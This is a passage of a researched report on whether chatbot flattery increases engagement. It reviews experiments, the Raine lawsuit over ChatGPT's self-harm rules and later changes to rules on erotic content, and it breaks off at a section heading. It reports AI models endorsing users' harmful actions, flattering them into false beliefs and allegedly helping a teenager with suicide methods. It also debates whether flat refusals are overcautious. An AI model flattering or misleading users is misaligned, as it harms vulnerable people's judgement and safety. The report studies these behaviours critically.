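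## Experiments on whether sycophancy brings users back

Companies have a commercial reason to let a chatbot flatter people only if flattery makes people use it more. OpenAI's employees said the HH version of GPT-4o brought users back more often, but HH differed from its predecessor in several ways besides flattery, and OpenAI has published no figures. Academic researchers can't run experiments on ChatGPT's users, so they instead ask people whether they would use a flattering chatbot again, let them choose between chatbots, or study ratings and chat logs. The results conflict in places, partly because the researchers did not all measure the same kind of flattery.

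### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and seven that anyone can download. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 49% more often than human advisers did. The paper also describes this gap as a difference from the human rate of 39%, so the models' rate could be about 58% if the 49% is a relative increase, or about 88% if it means percentage points.

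The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. On a third set, 6,560 statements describing deception, forgery and other harmful acts, the endorsement rate was 47%. The figures for general advice and harmful acts count only responses that clearly took a side, and most did not. The typical model took a side in 885 of 3,027 responses about advice and 1,432 of 6,560 about harmful acts.

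Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such endorsement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, then read one reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported them or did not. The supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

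The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

| Participant's rating | Imagined quarrel, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varied author (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
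| I trust the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophancy increased willingness to return by 13% in both the first and third experiments. Flattery affected people's judgement much less when the conflict was real. Between those two experiments, its effect on willingness to make amends fell by almost two thirds, while its effect on willingness to return fell by only about a quarter. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", so many apparently did not notice that it was flattering them.

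A warm tone did not clearly affect whether people would return. Believing that a person had written the reply raised the rating by 0.67 points, about as much as flattery did in the live chat.

These experiments measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and people who tell a researcher they would use a chatbot again may never open it. They also compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the participant had done. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because they had found that people tended to interpret neutral replies as agreement. Their result shows that people prefer support to criticism. They did not test the smaller change a company might consider, which is making an already agreeable chatbot slightly more agreeable.

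### Adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested something closer to that choice. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to invest some money or how much tax a household owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots.

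One chatbot imitated ChatGPT's usual manner. The other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. Both were sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations raised by the ordinary version supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

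| Outcome | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot for a later task | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The last row is better evidence than a stated intention because participants knew that the choice would be carried out for a randomly selected 1% of them, which gave them some reason to answer honestly. Reuse fell by 1.5 percentage points with the extra flattery, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to roughly no change, so an increase is unlikely. The newer model raised reuse by more than three times as much as the extra flattery lowered it.

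Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination despite being sycophantic. They compared the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, with and without a chat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people leaning towards generosity give the stranger $2.00 without a chat and the others give $0.60, a gap of $1.40. If the two groups give $1.90 and $0.70 after talking to the chatbot, the gap has narrowed to $1.20. Across all 30 tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed such gaps by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted it would widen them. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on them.

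The most likely explanation is that the chatbot supplied useful information along with its flattery. People who talked to the ordinary version gave more accurate answers to questions that had a correct answer. Participants may also have discounted the chatbot's agreement because they expected it. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their first inclination than others did, which fits this second explanation.

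The researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies to see whether chatbots on the market were becoming more flattering. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering one. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no clear trend since 2024.

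The flat trend is only partly reassuring. It could mean that companies ignore how flattery affects engagement, but it could also mean that they have already found the amount users like best and have no commercial reason to add more. A survey of models can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures the models' behavior, not their developers' reasons for it.

### How both results can be true

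The two experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues went from a disapproving chatbot to one about as flattering as commercial products. Conlon and Schwardmann began with roughly that commercial level and went beyond it. Suppose a chatbot's appeal depends on its level of flattery, f, on a scale from 0 to 10:

appeal = 12f − f²

| Invented levels of flattery | Appeal |
|---|---|
| Critical chatbot (f = 2) | 20 |
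| Ordinary commercial chatbot (f = 6) | 36 |
| More flattering chatbot (f = 8) | 32 |

Raising flattery from 2 to 6 increases the chatbot's appeal by 16, but raising it from 6 to 8 lowers its appeal by 4. Two experimenters who each tested only one of these steps would reach opposite conclusions about whether people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point".

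The tasks differed too. Someone estimating a tax bill to earn a bonus loses money if the chatbot agrees with a wrong answer, while someone describing a row with a sister has no correct answer to check against and more pride at stake. The amount of flattery that best brings users back is therefore probably higher in conversations about relationships than in those about tax. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views on subjects closer to their identity, and their participants were less keen to consult the chatbot about moral decisions than about other kinds.

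If appeal follows such a curve, commercial pressure would push a blunt chatbot towards flattery only up to the level users like best, which might not be good for them. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, endorsing users as much as commercial chatbots typically do made them less willing to repair a relationship.

### Flattery and good listening

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may just be good manners. Social psychologists use the term "receptiveness" for language that shows willingness to engage with a view the speaker doesn't share, such as by acknowledging the other person's reasons before disagreeing. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue that common tests of "social sycophancy", which look for validation, positivity and indirect language, penalise such language.

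The researchers began with Reddit posts where the top human comment had blamed the poster. Among replies that also blamed the poster, the more receptive ones tended to score as more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.64 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers then had a model rewrite the human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. A reply could therefore tell someone plainly that they had behaved badly and still score as more sycophantic than a rude version of the same judgement.

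The researchers showed 200 participants pairs of replies with the same verdict. Participants rated the receptive rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and said they would rather take their own problems to the person who wrote the receptive version. Rewriting chatbot replies, which were already fairly receptive, raised the quality rating by only 0.13 points. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong had much the same preferences, so sympathy for the poster does not explain the results.

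This doesn't overturn the main result in Science, because Cheng and colleagues counted whether a model endorsed the user's action, and a polite reply that calls the action wrong would not qualify. But it does suggest that the critical chatbot in their experiments may have lost people's goodwill partly through the way it criticised them. If so, a more receptive critic could regain some of it without changing its verdict. The warm tone that Cheng and colleagues tested differs from receptiveness, since a reply can be friendly without engaging with the user's reasons.

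Isley and colleagues also measured whether a model changes its verdict to suit the user. They gave the model each conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. A pair scores 1 if the model blames the user more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames the user less and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. A model that does not favour the user averages 0.5. If, across 100 conflicts, a model blames the user more in the neutral version 20 times, less 8 times and equally 72 times, it averages (20 + 72 × 0.5) ÷ 100, or 0.56, which indicates some favouritism.

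Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not tend to favour whoever was telling the story. This is compatible with the high endorsement rates in Science, partly because the models are newer and partly because a model that is lenient towards everyone would also score 0.5. Such a model would side with many people whom Reddit's readers condemned, but it would be just as lenient in the neutral version.

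When the researchers told the models to be more receptive, Claude's agreement score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Having each model settle on its judgement first and then rewrite the reply made both much more receptive, with agreement scores of only 0.48 and 0.50. A company can therefore make a chatbot more receptive without making it agree more, but telling it to be receptive may not be enough.

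### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Testing whether people tire of a chatbot's manner takes more than one conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot's behaviour was, meaning how much it joked, claimed feelings, talked about itself and showed a personal interest in the user.

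The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector makes the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder. In simulated conversations, asking chatbots to change their manner had little effect on those steered this way but a large effect on those given written instructions. The researchers used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

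The trial separates liking from wanting, a distinction from research on addiction. People usually want what they enjoy, but a gambler, for example, may keep playing after the pleasure has gone. Participants rated how engaging the chatbot was after each conversation, as a measure of liking. The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of how sad they felt that the conversations had finished.

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people slowly tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They rated both as equally helpful throughout.

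By contrast, sadness at the end of the week was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose over the month for everyone, a little faster for people with a warm chatbot. By the end, those people also rated their likelihood of seeking companionship from AI in future almost 6 points higher. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, the warm versions had no clear effect on this intention a month later.

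Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting without liking, and warn that it could lead to dependence. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. That estimate is shaky because it relies on a one-sided statistical test and on trends fitted to a few weekly answers per person. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect sadness about the ending rather than craving.

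As a behavioural measure, the study let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Warm versions did not lead to more goodbyes than cold ones on average. A month of warm conversation also did not improve people's emotional or social health on any of the study's measures.

The trial supports the idea that appeal peaks and then declines as warmth increases. People found the moderately warm setting of +0.5 most engaging and grew most attached to it, while the warmest setting put some of them off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models and placed the typical 2025 release at about +0.28. This suggests companies could still gain some appeal by making their chatbots warmer, and the models had become warmer between 2023 and 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots had already reached the point where more flattery was unwelcome.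 The two findings need not conflict, because warmth differs from taking the user's side in an argument. But warmer settings of the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic on standard tests, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from jokes and personal interest.

The experiment also can't show whether warmth brings people back. Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for finishing each week, and 91% of those who started treatment reached the final session. Dropout did not differ between the warm and cold versions, as one would expect if people were coming back for the money. Outside an experiment, fading enjoyment would tend to reduce use and growing attachment would tend to increase it, but these data don't show which effect would be stronger.

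### What users' ratings reward

Field data can show what people do when no researcher is paying them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or writing every message in a courtship. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the findings are unfavourable to Claude.

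The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-ups across more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations that an AI classifier had flagged as a moderate or severe risk received a higher share than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of risk and in every subject area.

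Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because they later regretted it, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A company can therefore use thumbs-ups to detect harm that users notice, but it would mistake an unnoticed delusion for a success.

Validation may not have caused the higher ratings. People who seek reassurance may rate generously whatever Claude says, and most users never press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a franker one. The ratings also don't measure whether users came back.

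Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would amplify the problem. They had Claude write up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful validation, then selected the best with a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. Selecting from more responses barely changed how often the chosen one was harmful. The reward model, which had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not favor harmful responses as users apparently did, but it did not select against them either.

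### Romance and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that more messages tended to follow when the chatbot flattered users by telling them that they or their ideas had grand significance. Romantic interest also predicted longer conversations, more than twice as long.

The researchers had 391,562 messages from only 19 people. For each message, they counted how many more followed in the same conversation. They then compared messages that expressed romantic interest with those that did not, adjusting for how far into the conversation each one came.

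This method can find a strong link between romance and conversation length even if romance doesn't make conversations longer. Suppose, in an invented example, that a man's conversations with a chatbot last 14 messages when he asks about spreadsheets and 400 when he is lonely in the evening. He declares his love only in the evening conversations. Halfway through, a spreadsheet conversation has 7 messages left and an evening one has 200, so declarations of love will predict much longer conversations. But he might have talked all evening anyway because he was lonely. Long conversations could also lead to romance, since people seldom declare their love to a chatbot early in a conversation.

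The 19 people were also unusual. All the logs came from users or relatives who reported that a chatbot had done psychological harm, many through a support group and some after journalists had covered their cases. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. If most people find a chatbot's declaration of love ridiculous and close the app, the study would not include them. The logs therefore can't show how a typical user responds to the same message.

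An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning users either a chatbot that declines romance or the current version. This design would be easier to defend than making a chatbot more romantic to see who is harmed.

### People who leave because of flattery

Flattery can also drive users away. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for discussions of sycophancy between July and December 2025, collecting 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. Some users reported moving to rivals, including one who switched to Grok after testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas and finding that it supported them all. Others kept using ChatGPT for practical tasks but stopped confiding in it.

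Many users kept using ChatGPT but wrote instructions telling it to challenge them, phrased questions to hide the answer they wanted, or learned to skip the compliments. Others valued the validation, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, and some credited it with saving their lives. By a rough count of emotional words, 10% of discussions were positive and 9% were negative.

The researchers did not count how many people left, and forum posts would be a poor way to measure this. People who quietly stop using ChatGPT have little reason to post about it, and those who enjoy flattery may not recognise it as such, so they may never use the words the researchers searched for. The posts do show that the same compliments attract some users and repel others. A company that looked only at its average return rate could miss both effects if they cancelled out.

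### Return visits remain unmeasured

Cheng and colleagues measured participants' stated intention to return, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured a choice that had a small chance of being carried out. The delusion study measured conversation length. None of the studies followed unpaid users for weeks to see whether a more flattering chatbot brought more of them back. Chai published 30-day retention results for its companion app, but it was testing responses chosen to be engaging, which may not have been flattering.

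Outsiders would struggle to run such a test because the effects that matter to a company are so small. For a retention rate p and a difference d, both written as decimals, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

people per arm = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If 40% of users return the next day and flattery raises that to 40.8%, a test needs about 60,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. With 1,000 in each arm, slightly more than Kirk and colleagues had in their warm and cold groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 percentage points.

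Companies such as OpenAI and Meta have enough users to run this test. They could compare the current version of a chatbot with a franker, equally capable one, which would avoid making any chatbot more sycophantic. The test would need to run longer than the week Meta usually allows, because the people in Kirk's trial were still changing their minds about their chatbots after a month.

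## Rules for conversations about suicide: the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, have made the most direct public allegation that a chatbot company weakened a refusal rule to keep people talking. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using earlier versions of GPT-4o than the flattering update that OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI began releasing that update 13 days after he died, so it played no part in his death.

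Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) included claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, though another family had already sued Character.AI.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed later by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, quotes Adam's chats at length. It alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages, yet nothing stopped the conversations. The plaintiffs chose these extracts from thousands of chats, so we can't tell from them how ChatGPT usually replied to him, but even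 one reply of this kind would be a serious failure.

### What the family says OpenAI changed

The original complaint argued that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market. *Amended Complaint* (2025), the lawyers' summary for journalists, describes how the amended version, dated 22 October 2025, changed the allegation from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The family now says that OpenAI had a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, replaced it in May 2024 with an instruction to keep talking, and weakened its protections again in February 2025.

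The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's motive was engagement, and that the company came to see refusals as a disruption that weakened users' attachment to ChatGPT and shortened the time they spent on it. The evidence is circumstantial. The first change came five days before the launch of GPT-4o, which Altman had allegedly moved up to beat a Google announcement by one day, and OpenAI's valuation then rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. In setting out the motive, the complaint quotes no internal message or test result that connects the self-harm rule to usage figures.

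It does give figures for Adam's own use. In January 2025 he had a few dozen chats a day, of which 1.6% contained self-harm language. In April he had about 300 a day, of which 17% did. If "a few dozen" means 36, chats containing self-harm language rose from fewer than one a day to about 50. In their summary, the lawyers attribute the growth to the February rule change, writing, "The strategy worked." One person's history can't establish that. A teenager whose condition was getting worse might have turned to ChatGPT more often under either rule, and the instruction to stay in the conversation had already been in place for nine months by February.

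### What the rules said

OpenAI has published its behaviour rules, so anyone can compare them with the allegation.

| Rules | Requests for harmful content | A user who confides suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Not covered in the passage the family relies on |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should not change or quit the conversation" |
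| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Same ban | "should never change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, 27 October 2025 | Same ban, with new wording on implied risk | Same as February |

The 2022 document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, guided the people who wrote and labelled training examples. The passage at issue covers what to do if a user "requests inappropriate content" and suggests the refusal "I can't answer that". Fortune (2023) described the guidelines in the same way more than two years before the lawsuit. The amended complaint describes the passage as an order to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". The passage's wording is narrower, because someone who writes that they feel like dying has not asked for content that promotes suicide. Labellers may still have applied the rule as broadly as the complaint describes.

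In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is one of the "rules", which users and outside developers cannot override. The instruction to stay in the conversation is a "default", which they can override, and the sentence after it refers back to the ban. The lawyers' summary reverses this order by calling staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban secondary. OpenAI also wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it had already used in training. The advice to stay could therefore have begun to affect ChatGPT's behaviour before or after the document was published in May 2024.

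The family's account of February 2025 is partly right. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) omits self-harm from its list of disallowed content and covers it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. But it keeps the ban under a separate heading, at the level that users and developers can't override. In one example, a user asks about ways to die. The approved reply declines, offers sympathy and gives a crisis number, while a reply that lists methods counts as a violation. The lawyers are therefore wrong to say that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not imminent. They concede in the amended complaint that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests".

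The stronger criticism is that the rules required ChatGPT never to quit the conversation but set no point, whether after an hour or three months, at which it should do something different. They also gave little guidance on people who hint at suicide without mentioning it. The Raines argue in their complaint that an instruction to "assume best intentions" made this worse by discouraging the model from treating an ambiguous question as a warning. Under OpenAI's October revision, ChatGPT should respond protectively when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the user hasn't stated an intention. This appears to address the gap the family had identified.

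### Refusing, redirecting or staying

There is a reasonable clinical case for having a chatbot continue a conversation about suicide. A person who admits to suicidal thoughts late at night may not have told anyone else, and "I can't answer that" could feel like a rejection and discourage them from telling a person. A chatbot that continues can repeat the number of a crisis line, ask whether someone is nearby and respond if things get worse. Studies of human interviewers have generally found that asking people directly about suicide does not make them more suicidal, so there is no good reason to treat the subject as dangerous.

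OpenAI's examples follow this reasoning. In the February version, the approved reply to a user who says they might kill themselves acknowledges the pain, suggests contacting someone they trust and gives two crisis services. The February version labels two other replies as violations. One changes the subject, and the other does no more than say that the assistant is not a therapist and give a helpline.

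The amended complaint cites an open letter of 17 September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need". It would then tell the user to contact a trusted person or the 988 crisis line. Their reasoning has merit. A trained crisis worker who stays on the line can judge the danger and arrange help. A chatbot can do neither, and its constant availability may make it easier for the user to put off telling a parent or a doctor.

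The letter doesn't support a return to the 2022 wording, though. A message that gives a phone number and a reason to use it redirects the user, whereas "I can't answer that" only refuses. The clinicians and OpenAI agree that ChatGPT should withhold harmful information and point to human help, but they disagree about what it should do next. On that question, the letter offers expert opinion rather than trial results, and OpenAI's clinician-graded tests don't track whether users sought help after each kind of reply.

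The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's later rules for teenagers, wants companies to be more protective of younger users and says that time with AI should be balanced with human contact. A rule to stay and listen is easier to defend for someone having one bad evening than for a 16-year-old who, by March 2025, was spending nearly four hours a day with ChatGPT.

### Safeguards in long conversations

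The worst replies the family quotes broke the rules in force at the time. Helping with a suicide method or note would have violated the 2024 and 2025 versions as plainly as the 2022 guidelines. The model was also failing to follow the rules, so the change in them can't fully explain what happened.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post on how ChatGPT handles people in distress. The company admitted that as a conversation gets longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules.

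An instruction never to quit is riskier in a system with this fault. Even a constant error rate adds up. If each reply has a probability e of breaking the rules, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad reply in n replies is:

chance of at least one bad reply = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a safeguard failed in one of every 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one failure would be 1% over ten replies, 26% over 300 and 95% over 3,000. If the failure rate rose to one in 100 as the conversation grew, the chance would reach 95% after 300 replies at that rate. A safeguard that works well in a short test can therefore be inadequate for someone who sends hundreds of messages a day.

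OpenAI's tests seem to have missed this. The amended complaint cites the GPT-5 safety report, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The test with longer conversations may also have used harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. The plaintiffs infer that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on single prompts before release.

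Other companies have the same difficulty. Anthropic tests Claude by having it take over real conversations that have already become worrying, and reports that changing direction is harder at that point because the model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said before. A chatbot's safeguards can therefore weaken in long conversations even if its developer never tried to prolong them.

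When OpenAI learned of the problem could matter a great deal in court. TIME reports that the family's lawyers will have to prove the company knew of the risks and disregarded them. In its post, OpenAI says only that it had learned about the weakness "over time".

### OpenAI's defence and later changes

OpenAI first offered its sympathy and told Fortune (2025) that it was reviewing the filing. After the complaint was amended, it declined to discuss specifics, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. OpenAI denies the allegations, and argued in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing safety measures.

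The 100 referrals only partly help OpenAI. They suggest that ChatGPT often did what its rules required, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had built it to ignore suicidal users. But they also mean that it repeatedly detected the danger and, if the family's extracts are accurate, still gave Adam Raine replies that the rules prohibited. The argument about terms of use concerns who is legally responsible, not whether the rule was a good one.

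After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and set up an expert council on wellbeing. In their amended complaint, the Raines object that parents have to find and switch on the controls, and that none of the council's eight members specialises in suicide prevention. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says the principles put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and encourage teenagers to seek support offline. OpenAI was also starting to use software that estimates a user's age and applies the teenage safeguards when it is unsure. Unlike the parental controls, this could protect a teenager whose parents don't know there is a problem.

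The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still said that ChatGPT should never change or quit a conversation about mental health. Five days earlier, the family had accused OpenAI of adopting that wording for profit.

The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* still described the case as ongoing in spring 2026, and similar suits have followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In one week of October, five private complaints joined those of the eight states (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) brought three suits that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight state suits provide less independent evidence than their number suggests,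 because the states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

### What remains unknown about the motive

OpenAI adopted a written instruction to stay in conversations about suicide, as the Raine family says. It also kept its ban on helping people harm themselves, which the family often misdescribes. Neither fact shows why OpenAI made the change.

An update to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the February 2025 version was meant to let people use AI "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping guardrails against real harm. This general explanation doesn't cover the wording on suicide. The example replies read like an attempt to follow advice about supportive listening. OpenAI kept the instruction while being sued over it, which suggests that the company believes in it, though a lawyer might also have warned that removing it would look like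 an admission of fault.

The commercial motive is plausible too, since OpenAI was tracking return visits by then and a chatbot that continues the conversation is likely to be used more than one that refuses. The same sentence could have pleased both staff worried about people in crisis and staff worried about growth. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had consulted more than 90 physicians, but that doesn't settle the question of motive unless some of them advised on the wording before May 2024.

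Drafts of the rule, any clinical advice behind it and messages from the people who approved it would be better evidence. So would the results of any A/B test OpenAI ran between a version that refused and one that stayed in the conversation, because they would show whether staff measured return visits, harmful replies or both. The Raines' lawyers can seek these records through the court, and the 42 states' subpoenas may also produce some of them.

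## Sexual and romantic content: rule changes at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

A company has a stronger case for loosening its rules on sexual content than its rules on suicide. Erotic writing for adults is legal in most countries, many people want it, and a chatbot that won't write a love scene for a novelist is probably too strict. OpenAI, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, maker of the chatbot Grok) have each decided to refuse fewer requests for sexual content. Reporters have linked all three decisions to efforts to get people to use the chatbots more, but the evidence for that link is uneven.

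### OpenAI and Replika

Replika is an app for creating a chatbot friend. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, it used a language model that OpenAI offered to outside developers. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

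Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. In memos and on Slack, staff argued about whether to let the Replika app use the technology. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

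OpenAI didn't start measuring its audience closely until 2023, so the pressure that came later probably didn't affect this decision. The users' distress suggests dependence, but it surfaced when Replika started charging for something they had come to rely on. A company that allows romantic chat and then restricts it can hurt its most attached users, which is a good reason to settle the rule before launch.

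### The plan for adult erotica

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He wanted it to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. When people criticised the decision, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025) reported. After announcing the feature, OpenAI said it would ask its new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

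The Code Orange memo, which set a target of 5% more daily users, came the same month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries discuss the target and erotica together, and write that OpenAI hopes giving users more control will keep them coming back. The link between the target and erotica is their inference. Competition could also explain the change, since Grok already had a "Spicy" mode, and Altman may have meant what he said about adults.

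OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's erotic mode in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot. It delayed the launch twice, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the pushback from employees, advisers and investors that came before the decision. One adviser warned that the company could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) reported. Critics mainly feared that the feature would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material.

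OpenAI gave two reasons of its own. It told reporters it was refocusing on other products, which was also its explanation for closing the Sora video app that week. It also said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Both could be true, but if OpenAI is waiting for research, it ought to publish that research before reviving the feature, rather than reviving it as soon as it has staff to spare. In September 2026 there was still no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

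The investors' objections suggest that commercial pressure does not always loosen rules. Erotica might have brought people back more often, but it might also have driven away advertisers and business customers, and a scandal would have lowered the company's value.

### Meta's exemption for romantic role-play

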